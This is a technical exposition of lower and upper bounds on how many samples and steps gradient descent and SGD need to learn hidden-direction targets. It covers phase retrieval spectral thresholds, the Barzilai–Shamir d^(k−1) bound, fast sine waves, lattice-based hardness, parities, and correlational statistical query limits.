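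Because w starts tiny, the neuron's predictions are at first negligible beside the labels, and each step multiplies w by 1 + η·A, with A computed from the truncated labels. The part of w along u grows by a factor of about 1 + 6η per step, and the rest by about 1 + 2η. The part along u starts about √d times smaller than the rest and catches up after about log d/(8η) steps. The length of w takes about 2.5·log d/η steps to grow from d^(−15) to order 1, twenty times as long, so w points almost along u well before truncation affects the neuron. Once w is near u, the gradient pulls it towards u with a strength proportional to the remaining distance.

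Starting at d^(−15), which is 10^(−60) for d = 10,000, makes the proof easier. Kovačević and colleagues say that a less extreme start would work with a longer argument. Their simulations started at a scale of 1/d², with M = 8 and n = 10·d, and the number of steps grew in proportion to log d.

Progress toward the hidden direction grows exponentially at the same rate in full-batch descent and one-pass SGD, and both need about log d units of time. One-pass SGD uses on the order of d fresh examples per unit, or d·log d in total, while full-batch descent reuses the same set of about d examples throughout. Reusing examples therefore reduces the data needed by a factor of about log d, but not the computation, since both methods compute on the order of d·log d single-example gradients.

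### The exact constant for spectral methods

Mondelli and Montanari determine the constant in "on the order of d samples" for weak recovery in phase retrieval with vanishing noise. For real signals the threshold is n/d = 1/2. Above it, a *spectral method*, which takes the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the data, succeeds, while below it no estimator does better than a random guess. Half as many equations as unknowns can be enough because weak recovery requires only an alignment above zero. For complex signals, which have twice as many unknowns, the threshold is 1.

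The matrix has the same form as A, but each example has weight T(y_i) instead of y_i. With the original weights y_i, Netrapalli and colleagues proved success with d·(log d)³ samples, and Candès and colleagues reduced this to d·log d. Full-batch flow computes the same eigenvector, so its failure theorem shows that the last logarithm cannot be removed without changing the weights. Chen and Candès reduced the number of samples to order d by discarding the largest labels.

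Mondelli and Montanari found the best weights for real signals:

T(y) = (y − 1)/(y + √(2n/d) − 1).

At the threshold this becomes 1 − 1/y, so a label of 100 gets weight 0.99 and a label of 0.01 gets weight −99. Large labels no longer dominate, and much of the information comes from small ones. An input with a label near zero is almost perpendicular to u, and its negative weight pushes the estimate away from it. Mondelli and Montanari show that the method cannot reach the threshold if none of its weights are negative.

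They also tested the complex version on a photograph of Botticelli's "The Birth of Venus", using simulated diffraction measurements in place of Gaussian inputs. Their method gave a good estimate at n/d = 4, while the method of Chen and Candès needed n/d = 12 for a similar result.

Two papers from August 2026 extend these thresholds. *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* (2026) shows that an iterative algorithm designed for Gaussian data reaches the sharp thresholds for weak and strong recovery from a random start, without a spectral estimate. Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo (2026), in *Spectral Phase Transitions in Gaussian Multi-Index Models*, find the optimal spectral method for targets with several hidden directions.

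### The exact constant for a trained neuron

Gradient descent does not choose its weights T(y) optimally. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, calculate how much worse this is than the optimal choice when full-batch descent trains a single neuron on z² from a random start. They use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, and so limits the effect of very large labels on the gradient. The neuron's activation is either GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU, or 9·(1 − exp(−z²/9)), which behaves like z² near zero and levels off at 9.

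Training has two phases. Montanari and Wang prove that during any fixed number of steps the alignment with u stays near zero as d grows, for the same reason that relabelling fails. The neuron still changes in this first phase, because it begins to fit accidental features of the training data. The second phase depends on the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, at the point that training has reached. The Hessian is again a weighted sum of the matrices x_i·x_iᵀ, with weights that depend on the loss, the activation and the steps taken so far. If n/d is above a threshold, the Hessian has an isolated negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector is partly aligned with u, and descent can escape in that direction over about log d steps.

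The threshold rises during the first phase:

| Activation | n/d needed at the start | After 10 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU | 4.35 | 5.85 | about 6.0 |
| 9·(1 − exp(−z²/9)) | 2.0 | 3.2 | about 3.6 |

The long-run values are about twelve and seven times the optimal value of 1/2. In simulations with d between 1,000 and 4,000 and 60 runs per setting, the share of successful runs rose sharply near both values. Starting the GeLU neuron from the best spectral estimate reduced the number of samples it needed by a factor of about five.

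The two phases also explain *grokking*, the sudden improvement on new data long after a network has started to fit its training data. With GeLU and d = 5,000, Montanari and Wang found that the network did not learn u at n/d = 5. The error on new data stayed high for about 300 steps at n/d = 10 and about 100 steps at n/d = 15 before it fell. At n/d = 50 the delay almost disappeared.

Montanari and Wang prove the Hessian thresholds for any fixed number of steps and, if training settles down, for the long-run limit. The hypothesis that descent then follows the negative eigenvector over log d steps rests on a heuristic argument and the simulations. At moderate d the two phases overlap, so a run may find u with somewhat fewer samples than the long-run threshold, because the first phase has not yet raised the requirement to its final value.

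## Ordinary SGD on a neural network: a lower bound without the sphere

Spherical SGD rescales the weights after every step, but people who train neural networks use many neurons and do not rescale them. Barzilai and Shamir study this ordinary form of SGD, with one fresh example per step, and prove the d^(k−1) lower bound for it when the target is bounded and k ≥ 2.

Their predictor has the form h(Wx). Here W is the m × d matrix of first-layer weights, with one row per neuron, and h is the rest of the network. The number of neurons m is the *width*. The function h can be a plain sum of activations, a deep network or a transformer, and its own parameters may change during training by SGD or by some other method. The proof follows only W, which SGD updates by

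W ← W − η·(gradient of the loss with respect to W).

### What changes when the weights can grow

For a single neuron without rescaling, the alignment is α = (w·u)/‖w‖, and each step changes both the numerator and the denominator. A step of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. For example, a sideways step of 0.01 turns a vector of length 1 by about 0.57 degrees and a vector of length 10 by about 0.057 degrees. The gradient also depends on the length, since it contains the activation's slope at w·x. The drift of α therefore depends on both α and ‖w‖, whereas on the sphere it depends on α alone.

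A proof that SGD succeeds can get around this by using a very small learning rate. Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025), in *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data with Vanilla Stochastic Gradient Descent*, do this for one ReLU neuron trained with the correlation loss, using a learning rate slightly below d^(−k/2), as on the sphere. They show that the length of w then stays between half and one and a half times its starting value throughout the search, so they can treat it as nearly constant. For Gaussian inputs with equal variance in all directions and k ≥ 3, slightly more than d^(k−1) samples are enough for weak recovery, the same as for spherical SGD. Their condition on the Hermite coefficients excludes odd k above 1, because ReLU has no odd Hermite terms beyond degree 1.

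A lower bound has to hold for any learning rate, and larger ones may make the weights grow to many times their starting length.

The noise is the other difficulty, because the coefficient in front of each example depends on that example and, through the current weights, on all the earlier ones. Lower bounds based on statistical queries replace this noise with an adversary's errors or with convenient random errors. Barzilai and Shamir criticize this substitution and analyze the noise that SGD actually produces.

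### SGD as a random walk

With gradients of the form a_t·x_t, the weights of a single neuron after T steps are

w_T = w_0 − η·(a_1·x_1 + a_2·x_2 + … + a_T·x_T).

If every a_t equals 1, the sum is the random walk from the first section. Its component along u has typical size η√T, and its length is about η√(dT), so their ratio is 1/√d for any learning rate and number of steps. For d = 10,000, η = 0.001 and a million steps, the component along u grows from 0.01 to about 1 and the length of w grows from 1 to about 100, so the alignment of w with u is still about 0.01.

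In real SGD, a_t depends on x_t. For the correlation loss, it is −y_t times the activation's slope at w·x_t. Barzilai and Shamir split each a_t·x_t into the population gradient, which is its average given all the earlier examples, and a remainder. The running sum of the remainders is a martingale, as in the spherical analysis, so its component along u grows only like √t.

Let μ be the greatest length that the population gradient has had so far. In the worst case, all the population gradients point along u, and after t steps the component of w along u is at most about

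1/√d + η√t + η·t·μ,

ignoring constants and logarithms. The terms come from the random start, the noise and the drift.

We need a lower bound on the length of w. The squared length of a sum is the sum of the squared lengths plus the cross products between different terms. Each squared length is about d, so together they contribute about η²·d·t. The cross products average to zero, and their total is smaller than this by a factor of about √d, because in high dimension a new example is almost perpendicular to the sum of the earlier ones. The length of w is therefore at least about 1 + η√(dt), minus a correction of order η·t·μ for the drift.

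Dividing the start and noise terms by this length gives exactly 1/√d. The drift contributes at most

η·t·μ/(η√(dt)) = μ√t/√d.

The alignment is therefore at most about (1 + μ√t)/√d, and it stays of order 1/√d until t reaches about 1/μ². The learning rate η cancels because a larger η speeds up the drift but lengthens w in the same proportion.

The argument still needs a bound on μ, which is small only while the alignment is small. Barzilai and Shamir bound the alignment by induction on the number of steps. If the alignment has been of order 1/√d up to step t − 1, the population gradients up to that point were small, so the alignment is still of order 1/√d at step t.

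### The gradient condition number

The comparison with a random walk can break down if a few steps are much larger than the rest. The bound on the noise along u uses the largest possible size of a_t, while the growth of w depends on its average size. For width 1, Barzilai and Shamir compare the two through the ratio

κ = (largest possible a_t²)/(smallest average of a_t² at any step so far),

which they call the *gradient condition number*. It equals 1 when all the coefficients have the same size. If a_t is 1 on one example in a thousand and 0 on the others, κ is 1,000. The direction of w then depends on a few examples.

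With this ratio included, the noise lengthens w by only about η√(dt/κ), and the bound on the alignment rises from √(1/d) to √(κ/d). For d = 10,000 and κ = 100, the bound rises from 0.01 to 0.1. Once κ is as large as d, the bound is 1, which any alignment satisfies.

In a network of width m, the gradient with respect to the first layer's outputs Wx has m entries, one per neuron. Let G be the greatest length this gradient can have. The condition number κ_T is G² divided by the smallest average squared component of the gradient along any unit vector v, at any step up to T. It may depend on m, but in most cases it should not grow with d, because the gradient has m entries rather than d.

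### Alignment between subspaces

In a network with many neurons, the next layer can add up their outputs with weights v, and the result v·(Wx) is the output of a single linear neuron with weight vector Wᵀv. The lower bound requires every such weight vector to be nearly perpendicular to the hidden directions, so bounding each row of W separately is not enough.

Barzilai and Shamir therefore measure the alignment between the row space of W, which consists of all vectors Wᵀv, and the task subspace, which the hidden directions span. Their measure ρ is the largest cosine between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. This equals the largest singular value of P_W·P_U, where P_W and P_U are the projections onto the two subspaces. For one neuron and one hidden direction, ρ = |α|.

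With m neurons and one hidden direction, ρ is about √(m/d) at a random start. For 100 neurons and d = 10,000 this is 0.1, although each neuron alone has an alignment of about 0.01. If the first layer has d linearly independent rows, they span the whole input space, so ρ is 1 before training starts and can't be used to tell whether the network has found the hidden direction.

A small ρ limits how well the network can fit the target. For Gaussian inputs and a target with information exponent k, the average product of the network's output and the target is at most ρ^k times the product of their root-mean-square sizes. With ρ = 0.01 and k = 3, this bound is a millionth of what a perfect match would give.

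The random-walk argument applies to any fixed combination Wᵀv. To cover all of them at once, Barzilai and Shamir apply it to a finite set of vectors v that comes close to every unit vector. The size of this set grows exponentially with m, and the noise bound depends on the logarithm of this size, so the bound becomes larger by a factor of √m.

### The general theorem

The theorem needs a function ψ(r) that bounds the length of the population gradient with respect to W whenever the subspace alignment is at most r. It must increase with r. Let p be the number of hidden directions, and let

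r* = C·√(κ·m·p·log(Tdp/δ)/d),

where C is a constant and κ is a bound on the gradient condition number. For fixed κ, m and p, r* is of order 1/√d up to logarithms. If κ_T does not exceed κ and

T ≤ 1/ψ(r*)²,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the subspace alignment stays below r* at every one of the first T steps.

The assumptions are fairly general. The inputs must average to zero, have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's in every direction, and have a squared length close to a fixed multiple of d. Gaussian inputs, random corners of a cube and random points on a sphere all qualify. The starting weights must be independent with mean 0 and variance 1/d, which gives each row a length of about 1. The length of the gradient with respect to Wx must never exceed a constant G. The learning rate must be below about 1/(κ²·√(md)), and d must exceed κ²·m² by some logarithmic factors, which limits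 the width.

The lower bound depends on the target mainly through ψ. To apply the theorem to a new problem, you have to show how quickly the population gradient vanishes as the first layer becomes perpendicular to the task subspace. For a fast sine wave, ψ is exponentially small in d, so the theorem implies that SGD needs exponentially many steps.

### From the gradient to d^(k−1)

For Gaussian inputs and the correlation loss, Barzilai and Shamir show that ψ(r) can be a constant times

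(1 + r√m)·r^(k−1).

As with a single neuron, averaging over the part of the input that does not affect the output shrinks the target's Hermite terms. Here, the term of degree j shrinks to at most ρ^j times its original size. The gradient also contains the input x as a factor, which can lower the degree by one, so the lowest remaining power of ρ is ρ^(k−1).

At r = 1/√d, ψ is about d^(−(k−1)/2), so 1/ψ² is d^(k−1). Without constants and logarithms, the numbers are:

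| Information exponent k | Population gradient at alignment 1/√d | Steps for d = 10,000 | Steps for d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | d^(−1/2) | 10 thousand | 1 million |
| 3 | d^(−1) | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| 4 | d^(−3/2) | 1 trillion | 10¹⁸ |

These are the thresholds that Ben Arous and colleagues found for spherical SGD, up to logarithms.

For k = 1 the population gradient does not shrink near the equator, so ψ is a constant and the theorem gives only a constant lower bound on the number of steps. Barzilai and Shamir handle this case with a separate argument. If the population gradient is at most some constant, the drift term μ√t/√d is at most of order √(t/d), so reaching an alignment of ε with one hidden direction takes at least on the order of ε²·d samples.

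A geometric argument leads to the same conclusion for a single neuron. After t steps, w is a linear combination of its starting value and the t examples SGD has used. The projection of u onto the span of these t + 1 random vectors has length about √((t + 1)/d), and no vector in the span can have a larger alignment with u. For d = 10,000, reaching an alignment of 0.5 takes at least about 2,500 examples, whatever the loss or learning rate.

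The bound also applies to targets with several hidden directions. Barzilai and Shamir give the example of a product φ(u_1·x)·φ(u_2·x)···φ(u_p·x), where φ is a bounded function with average zero, such as tanh, and the p directions are perpendicular to each other. The product's Hermite coefficients of degree j are averages of its j-th derivatives. With fewer than p derivatives, at least one factor is not differentiated. That factor averages to zero and is independent of the others, so the whole average is zero. The information exponent is therefore at least p. For tanh it is exactly p, so a product of five tanh factors requires about d⁴ samples.

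### A bounded relative of the cubic

The cubic is unbounded, but a bounded function with the same information exponent is

f(z) = sin z − 2.24·sin 2z.

The average slope of sin(az) for a standard Gaussian z is a·e^(−a²/2), and the factor 2.24 makes the two average slopes cancel. The average curvature is zero because f is odd. The average third derivative is about 1.8, so k = 3.

Suppose we train a neuron sin(w·x) on this target with the correlation loss. The coefficient of each example is −f(u·x)·cos(w·x). Its square is at most about 8.8, the largest value of f², because cos² is at most 1. The average of f² is about 1.6, and the average of cos² is at least one half. While w and u are nearly perpendicular, f(u·x) and cos(w·x) are almost independent, so the average squared coefficient is at least about 0.8. The condition number is therefore at most about 8.8/0.8 = 11 for any d.

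The table gives a trillion steps for k = 3 and d = 1,000,000. The bound in the proof is weaker because it divides d by κ·m·p·k·log(dp/δ) before raising it to the power k − 1. With κ = 11, one neuron, one hidden direction and a failure probability of 1%, the divisor is about 600 and the bound falls to about 2.7 million steps, even if every unspecified constant equals 1. With the same constants, d = 10,000 is too small for the theorem to apply. The result establishes the exponent k − 1 for large d but gives no useful step count at the sizes of practical networks.

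### What the conditions exclude

The general theorem allows other losses, but the d^(k−1) bound uses the correlation loss. On the sphere, this choice makes little difference because the average squared prediction is the same for every w when the Gaussian inputs have equal variance in every direction (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues, 2023, *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data*).

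Without the sphere, the average squared prediction depends on the length of w, so it adds a component along w to the population gradient. This component does not vanish at the equator. It changes only the length of w, but ψ has to bound the whole gradient. For the squared loss, ψ therefore stays above a constant, and the theorem as it stands does not give the d^(k−1) lower bound. A proof of that bound would have to treat the component along w separately.

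The proof needs a bounded target because a large label produces a large step. This rules out every non-constant polynomial. Among a hundred million Gaussian samples, the largest value of |z³ − 3z| is around 170, about seventy times its typical size. Truncating such labels might extend the proof, with extra logarithmic factors in the bound, but Barzilai and Shamir do not attempt this. For the cubic, the lower bound of d² still relies on the analysis of spherical SGD.

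In the theorem for two-layer networks, the prediction is the sum of σ(w_i·x) over all neurons, with no trainable output weights. The correlation loss is then a sum with one term per neuron, so each neuron trains as if the others were absent. Barzilai and Shamir therefore apply the width-1 argument to each neuron separately. The bound depends on the width only through logarithms, and the width can be any fixed power of d.

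In deeper networks the neurons interact, and the bound becomes (d/(κ·m·p·k))^(k−1), up to logarithms. For d = 1,000,000 and k = 3, a width of 100 lowers the bound by a factor of 10,000. The bound also holds only if the width is well below √d, which excludes many networks used in practice.

For two-layer networks, the upper limit on the learning rate is about 1/√d. For d = 10,000 this is 0.01, ten thousand times the rate in the spherical analysis for k = 3. At this limit, a single step is about as long as the starting weight vector. The proof requires the weights to change little during the first few steps, before the growth of their length becomes predictable. In deeper networks the limit is lower by a factor of about √m, and it also falls with κ².

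The two-layer theorem requires an activation whose slope is bounded and whose average squared slope stays above a positive constant however long w becomes. ReLU, GeLU and the sine function meet this condition. Barzilai and Shamir also list the logistic sigmoid, but this appears to be a mistake, because the sigmoid is flat far from zero and so its average squared slope tends to zero as w grows.

For two-layer networks, Barzilai and Shamir prove that the condition number κ_T stays bounded. As long as a neuron is nearly perpendicular to u, its slope and the label are almost independent, so the average of their squared product is close to the product of their average squares. The proof goes step by step, since a bounded κ keeps the alignment with u small, which in turn keeps κ bounded.

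For deep networks, the paper assumes that κ_T is bounded. It argues that this is reasonable because practitioners use batch normalization, skip connections and adaptive learning rates to keep gradients well behaved. The bound also has to hold only for the T steps the theorem covers, while the network has yet to find the hidden directions. But κ_T is defined as the worst case over all combinations of neurons, so a single neuron whose output the later layers don't use has zero gradient and makes κ_T infinite.

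At least one known construction violates the assumption. Abbe and Sandon designed an artificial network with which SGD learns parity functions, which statistical-query algorithms cannot learn efficiently. The network stores data in its weights, and the gradients of some neurons vanish during training, so κ_T diverges. Barzilai and Shamir leave open whether a large condition number occurs only in such artificial networks.

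Barzilai and Shamir prove their bound for SGD that uses one fresh example per step. They expect the same bound on the number of samples to hold for larger batches, with fewer steps, but they do not prove it. Like the spherical bound, theirs does not cover methods that transform the labels or reuse examples.

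## A fast sine wave: exponentially many steps

In the cases so far, the number of steps has been a power of d, up to logarithms, with the power set by the information exponent k. For the target sin(u·x), where u has length √d instead of 1, SGD needs more steps than any power of d, even though the information exponent is 1, the easiest value.

Let z be the projection of x onto the direction of u. As before, z is a standard Gaussian. The label is sin(√d·z), which for d = 10,000 is sin(100z). This goes through about 95 full waves as z moves from −3 to 3. If a neuron's weights are slightly off, its output doesn't stay aligned with these waves, and the product of its output and the label averages to almost zero.

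### An information exponent of 1 and a vanishing gradient

The first Hermite coefficient c_1 is the average slope of the link function, which here is √d·e^(−d/2). It is not zero, so k = 1, but it is only about 2·10^(−21) for d = 100 and about 10^(−2169) for d = 10,000. For sin z, with u of length 1, c_1 is 0.61, and one-pass SGD needs only about d samples.

Nearly all of the fast sine lies in Hermite terms of much higher degree. A term of odd degree j contributes e^(−d)·d^j/j! to the average squared label, which is the probability of j under a Poisson distribution with mean d. Terms of even degree contribute nothing. For d = 10,000, almost all the weight is therefore on degrees between 9,700 and 10,300.

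The information exponent gives the degree of the first non-zero term but not its size. For a fixed link function, the size is a constant and does not affect the power of d. The fast sine changes with d, and its c_1 shrinks exponentially as d grows, so Barzilai and Shamir keep the length of u fixed in their d^(k−1) bound and treat periodic targets separately.

The population loss has a simple exact form if the neuron is itself a sine, sin(w·x). The product of two sines is half the difference between two cosines, and the average of cos(v·x) over Gaussian inputs is e^(−‖v‖²/2). The average of sin(w·x)·sin(u·x) is therefore

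½·(e^(−‖w−u‖²/2) − e^(−‖w+u‖²/2)).

The correlation loss has a dip around u and a bump around −u, each about one unit wide, and is almost perfectly flat everywhere else. A random start of length 1 is about √d away from both.

Other neurons do no better. Barzilai and Shamir prove that, for any activation with a bounded slope, the population gradient is at most a constant times

(1 + √d)·exp(−(d/2)·(1 − α²)).

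The exponential factor takes these values:

| Alignment α | d = 100 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√d (random start) | 3·10^(−22) | 10^(−2171) |
| 0.5 | 5·10^(−17) | 10^(−1629) |
| 0.9 | 7·10^(−5) | 10^(−413) |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 6·10^(−44) |

For the cubic, SGD speeds up as it gains alignment, and the hard part is over once it reaches weak recovery. With the fast sine wave, SGD has no usable signal even at an alignment of 0.99 when d = 10,000. The gradient becomes noticeable only when the angle between w and u is around 1/√d radians, or about half a degree for this d.

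### The bound for two-layer networks

Barzilai and Shamir apply their general theorem to the two-layer networks of the previous section, with m neurons, Gaussian inputs and the correlation loss. The starting weights are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, and the learning rate is at most 1/d. The activation must meet the same slope conditions as before, and the sine does.

If d is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − 2m·exp(−d^(1/3)) the loss barely changes during the first exp(d^(1/3)) steps. At each of these steps, it differs from its starting value by at most e^(−Cd) times the sum of the neurons' root-mean-square outputs at that step and at the start. The constant C and the minimum d depend only on the activation.

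The formula gives about 2.3 billion steps for d = 10,000, which is only about 23 times d², and about 3·10^43 steps for d = 1,000,000. Barzilai and Shamir do not compute the smallest d for which the bound holds, so these numbers only illustrate how fast it grows.

The result holds when the width m is any power of d, because exp(−d^(1/3)) eventually falls below every power of 1/d. Extra neurons do not help, since each one again trains as if it were alone. This is true even when every neuron is a sine. The network would then contain the target exactly if one neuron reached w = u, but none gets near u.

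The exponent 1/3 comes from the proof, which works for any exponent below 1/2. The gradient is weak enough to allow a bound exponential in d itself, but the general theorem also requires d to be larger than the squared logarithm of the number of steps. This limits the bound to about exp(√d) steps, though the true number may be far larger.

### The earlier result with adversarial errors

Periodic targets were known to be hard long before this theorem, but the earlier proofs did not cover the noise in SGD. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) considered targets ψ(u·x), where ψ is any bounded periodic function that does not oscillate infinitely often and the direction of u is random. It allowed any predictor, including a network of any depth, and a broad class of smooth input distributions.

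He proved that the gradient of the squared loss at any fixed point barely depends on the direction of u. For Gaussian inputs, the gradient's variance over random directions of u is at most about exp(−c·min(d, ‖u‖²)), for some constant c. He also plotted the loss for a cosine neuron on a cosine target in two dimensions. Its only critical points are a maximum at zero and minima at u and −u, so there are no bad local minima. Gradient descent is difficult because the surface between these points is almost flat.

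An adversary argument turns the flat loss into a lower bound on the number of steps. Suppose an algorithm queries the gradient at a series of points, and an adversary may change each answer by up to ε. Let ε³ equal the bound on the variance. By Chebyshev's inequality, the true gradient at a given point differs from its average over all directions by more than ε with probability at most ε³/ε² = ε. The adversary can therefore almost always answer with that average, which contains no information about u. The chance that this fails at any point in T steps is at most T·ε. If the variance bound is 10^(−30), then ε is 10^(−10), and after a hundred million steps there is at least a 99% chance that the algorithm has received no information about u.

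Shamir points out that errors of this size are realistic for a computer with finite precision. But the adversary chooses its errors to remove the signal, whereas the noise in SGD comes from the examples and so contains information that is missing from the adversary's answers. Barzilai and Shamir had to prove that SGD on a two-layer network cannot use this information.

### Noisy labels and lattice problems

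Whether an algorithm that does not use gradients can find u depends on how accurate the labels are. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, studied labels that each differ from cos(u·x) by at most β.

If β is a small constant and u has length of order √d, an exhaustive search succeeds with on the order of d·log d examples. The search takes exponential time, but it shows that this many examples contain enough information to find the hidden direction.

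Song and colleagues show that if β is at least some fixed power of 1/d, every polynomial-time algorithm fails, provided that a problem about lattices is hard. A *lattice* is the set of all whole-number combinations of n independent vectors. The *shortest vector problem* is to find a lattice's shortest non-zero vector. In the approximate version, the vector found may be longer than the shortest by a factor of up to some power of n. Cryptographers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm, even on a quantum computer, solves the approximate version for every lattice.

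The link is a problem called *continuous learning with errors*. Its labels are the fractional part of u·x/(2π), plus a small error, and the task is to tell them from random labels. Multiplying a label by 2π and taking the cosine gives a slightly noisy value of cos(u·x). A random label becomes the cosine of a random angle, which can't be predicted from x. An efficient learner for the cosine would therefore tell the two cases apart, and earlier work had shown that an efficient way to do this would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in every lattice.

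This argument works for any smooth enough periodic function, including the sine, but only if u has length at least 4π√d, about 12.6 times the length in the theorem of Barzilai and Shamir. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) extends it to networks of ReLU neurons. A sum of ReLUs can reproduce a triangular wave exactly over a finite range. If the range is wide enough, Gaussian inputs almost never fall outside it, so examples from the network look the same as those from the endless wave.

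When the labels are almost perfect, Song and colleagues' algorithm learns the cosine in polynomial time from only d + 1 examples. Each label determines u·x up to its sign and a multiple of 2π. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so some combination of the inputs adds up to zero, and the same combination of the values u·x does too. This gives one equation whose only unknowns are signs and whole numbers. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, which finds short vectors in lattices, solves it, and u can then be found by solving linear equations. The method also recovers u exactly in phase retrieval from d + 1 noise-free examples.

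The labels must be accurate to about exp(−d³), ignoring logarithms in the exponent. For d = 100, that means more than 400,000 correct decimal digits. Neither theorem covers the noise levels between that accuracy and a power of 1/d.

### Whether the lattice assumption still stands

In August 2026, Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services posted a proposed polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which would have broken the assumption. The blogger fprox later updated his post *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* to say that the answer was no, and linked to a refutation in the proof checker Lean.

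In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for *module lattices*, which have additional algebraic structure. For modules of fixed rank, it takes about n^(log n) steps, slightly more than any polynomial. But the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports no improvement in attacks on unstructured lattices and adds that other results from Anthropic strengthen the theory behind them. It also mentions new classical attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

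Song and colleagues assume only that lattice problems are hard in general, so their result stands as of early December 2026, though the assumption remains unproved. Barzilai and Shamir's theorem does not depend on this assumption. If someone disproved it, an efficient algorithm for noisy cosines might exist, but SGD on a two-layer network would still need exponentially many steps.

### Parities: easy to solve, hard to query

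Parity functions are the discrete version of the fast wave. Each coordinate of x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is +1 if a secret subset of the coordinates contains an even number of ones, and −1 otherwise. The label equals cos(u·x), where u is π at the secret coordinates and 0 elsewhere. If the subset contains half of the coordinates, u has length about 2.2√d.

Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 in d unknown bits, one per coordinate, which record whether that coordinate belongs to the subset. Slightly more than d examples determine the bits, and Gaussian elimination finds them in about d³ operations. Like the LLL method, Gaussian elimination fails if the labels are noisy. If 1% of labels are wrong and d = 10,000, the chance that 10,000 equations are all correct is about 10^(−44).

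A *statistical query* (SQ) algorithm never sees individual examples. It asks for the average of a chosen function of x and y, and receives an answer that may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. For parities, these answers reveal almost nothing. The product of two different parities averages to zero, so a function with values between −1 and 1 can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² of them. Each query therefore rules out at most 1/τ² of the 2^d subsets. With d = 100 and τ = 10^(−6), an SQ algorithm needs about 10^18 queries. (A parity on only a few coordinates is easier, because there are far fewer subsets to rule out.)

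*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) reaches the same conclusion for gradients. For parities and periodic functions of u·x, the gradient at any fixed point is nearly the same whatever the target is, so a deeper or wider network does not help. The paper's experiments on parities support this.

SQ bounds are still an unreliable guide to SGD. In an example from Barzilai and Shamir, each input coordinate is ±1 and the label is one of the coordinates. SGD on a suitable sparse network identifies that coordinate in about log d steps. But an adversary who answers vector-valued queries with errors up to τ can force an SQ algorithm to make at least τ²·d/2 queries, which is 5,000 for d = 1,000,000 and τ = 0.1.

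### The network that learns parities

SGD can also succeed where every SQ algorithm fails. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) constructs an artificial network of polynomial size on which SGD learns parities almost perfectly in polynomially many steps. More generally, the paper shows that SGD, started from suitable weights, can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from polynomially many examples. The construction makes SGD carry out the steps of an arbitrary computer program, which for parities can be Gaussian elimination. It still works when small random noise disturbs every weight at every step.

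This is possible because a gradient on a single example contains the example. The network stores examples in its weights and later computes with them. An SQ algorithm cannot do this because it receives only averages.

Barzilai and Shamir's theorem does not apply to this network because the gradient condition number is infinite. A neuron that stores data must stop receiving updates, or later examples would overwrite the data, so its gradient has to be zero. The theorem also assumes independent random starting weights, whereas Abbe and Sandon design theirs so that SGD will run the program.

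## Smoothing the loss: from d^(k−1) to d^(k/2) samples

One-pass SGD needs about d^(k−1) samples, but the best lower bound for the wider family of methods that learn only through correlations with the label is about d^(k/2). For the cubic target with d = 10,000, these are 100 million and one million samples. Damian and colleagues closed the gap in 2023 by running one-pass SGD on a smoothed version of the loss.

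### Correlational queries

A *correlational statistical query* (CSQ) is a statistical query restricted to averages of y·h(x), where the algorithm chooses h. The tolerance τ is defined as before.

The population gradient of the squared loss is a query of this kind. If f_θ is a predictor with weights θ, the gradient of ½·(f_θ(x) − y)² is

f_θ(x)·∇f_θ(x) − y·∇f_θ(x).

The first term contains no label, so a learner that knows the input distribution can compute its average without data. For each weight, the average of the second term is one correlational query, with h equal to the derivative of f_θ with respect to that weight. The correlation loss leaves only the second term. A query about y² or any other transformed label is not correlational, so a CSQ algorithm cannot transform the labels.

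### The lower bound on the tolerance

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, showed that a two-layer network can learn a polynomial of a few hidden directions from about d² samples, provided that the polynomial's average curvature involves all of these directions. To show that the condition matters, they proved a CSQ lower bound for polynomials that violate it. Damian and colleagues restated the bound for any link function with information exponent k. A CSQ algorithm that makes q queries and ends with a correlation loss below ½ needs a tolerance of at most about

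τ = (log(qd)/d)^(k/4).

The proof is a counting argument like the one for parities. For any ε, one can choose about exp(c·ε²·d) unit vectors whose pairwise alignments are all at most ε, where c is a constant, so the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. By the Hermite formula, two targets with the same link function and alignment ε have a correlation of at most ε^k. Functions this close to uncorrelated cannot all correlate with the same h, so a single query can rule out at most 2/(τ² − ε^k) of them. If τ² is well above ε^k, the algorithm needs a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of candidates.

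When the number of queries q is polynomial in d, the argument works for ε as small as about √(log(qd)/d). The tolerance must therefore be below about ε^(k/2), which is d^(−k/4) up to logarithms. For k = 3 and d = 10,000, this is 0.001 if we ignore the logarithms.

### From tolerance to samples

An average over n examples typically differs from the true average by about 1/√n. Setting τ = 1/√n turns the bound on the tolerance into

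n ≥ d^(k/2), up to logarithms.

| Information exponent k | CSQ bound d^(k/2) for d = 10,000 | One-pass SGD, d^(k−1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 thousand | 10 thousand |
| 3 | 1 million | 100 million |
| 4 | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| 5 | 10 billion | 10¹⁶ |

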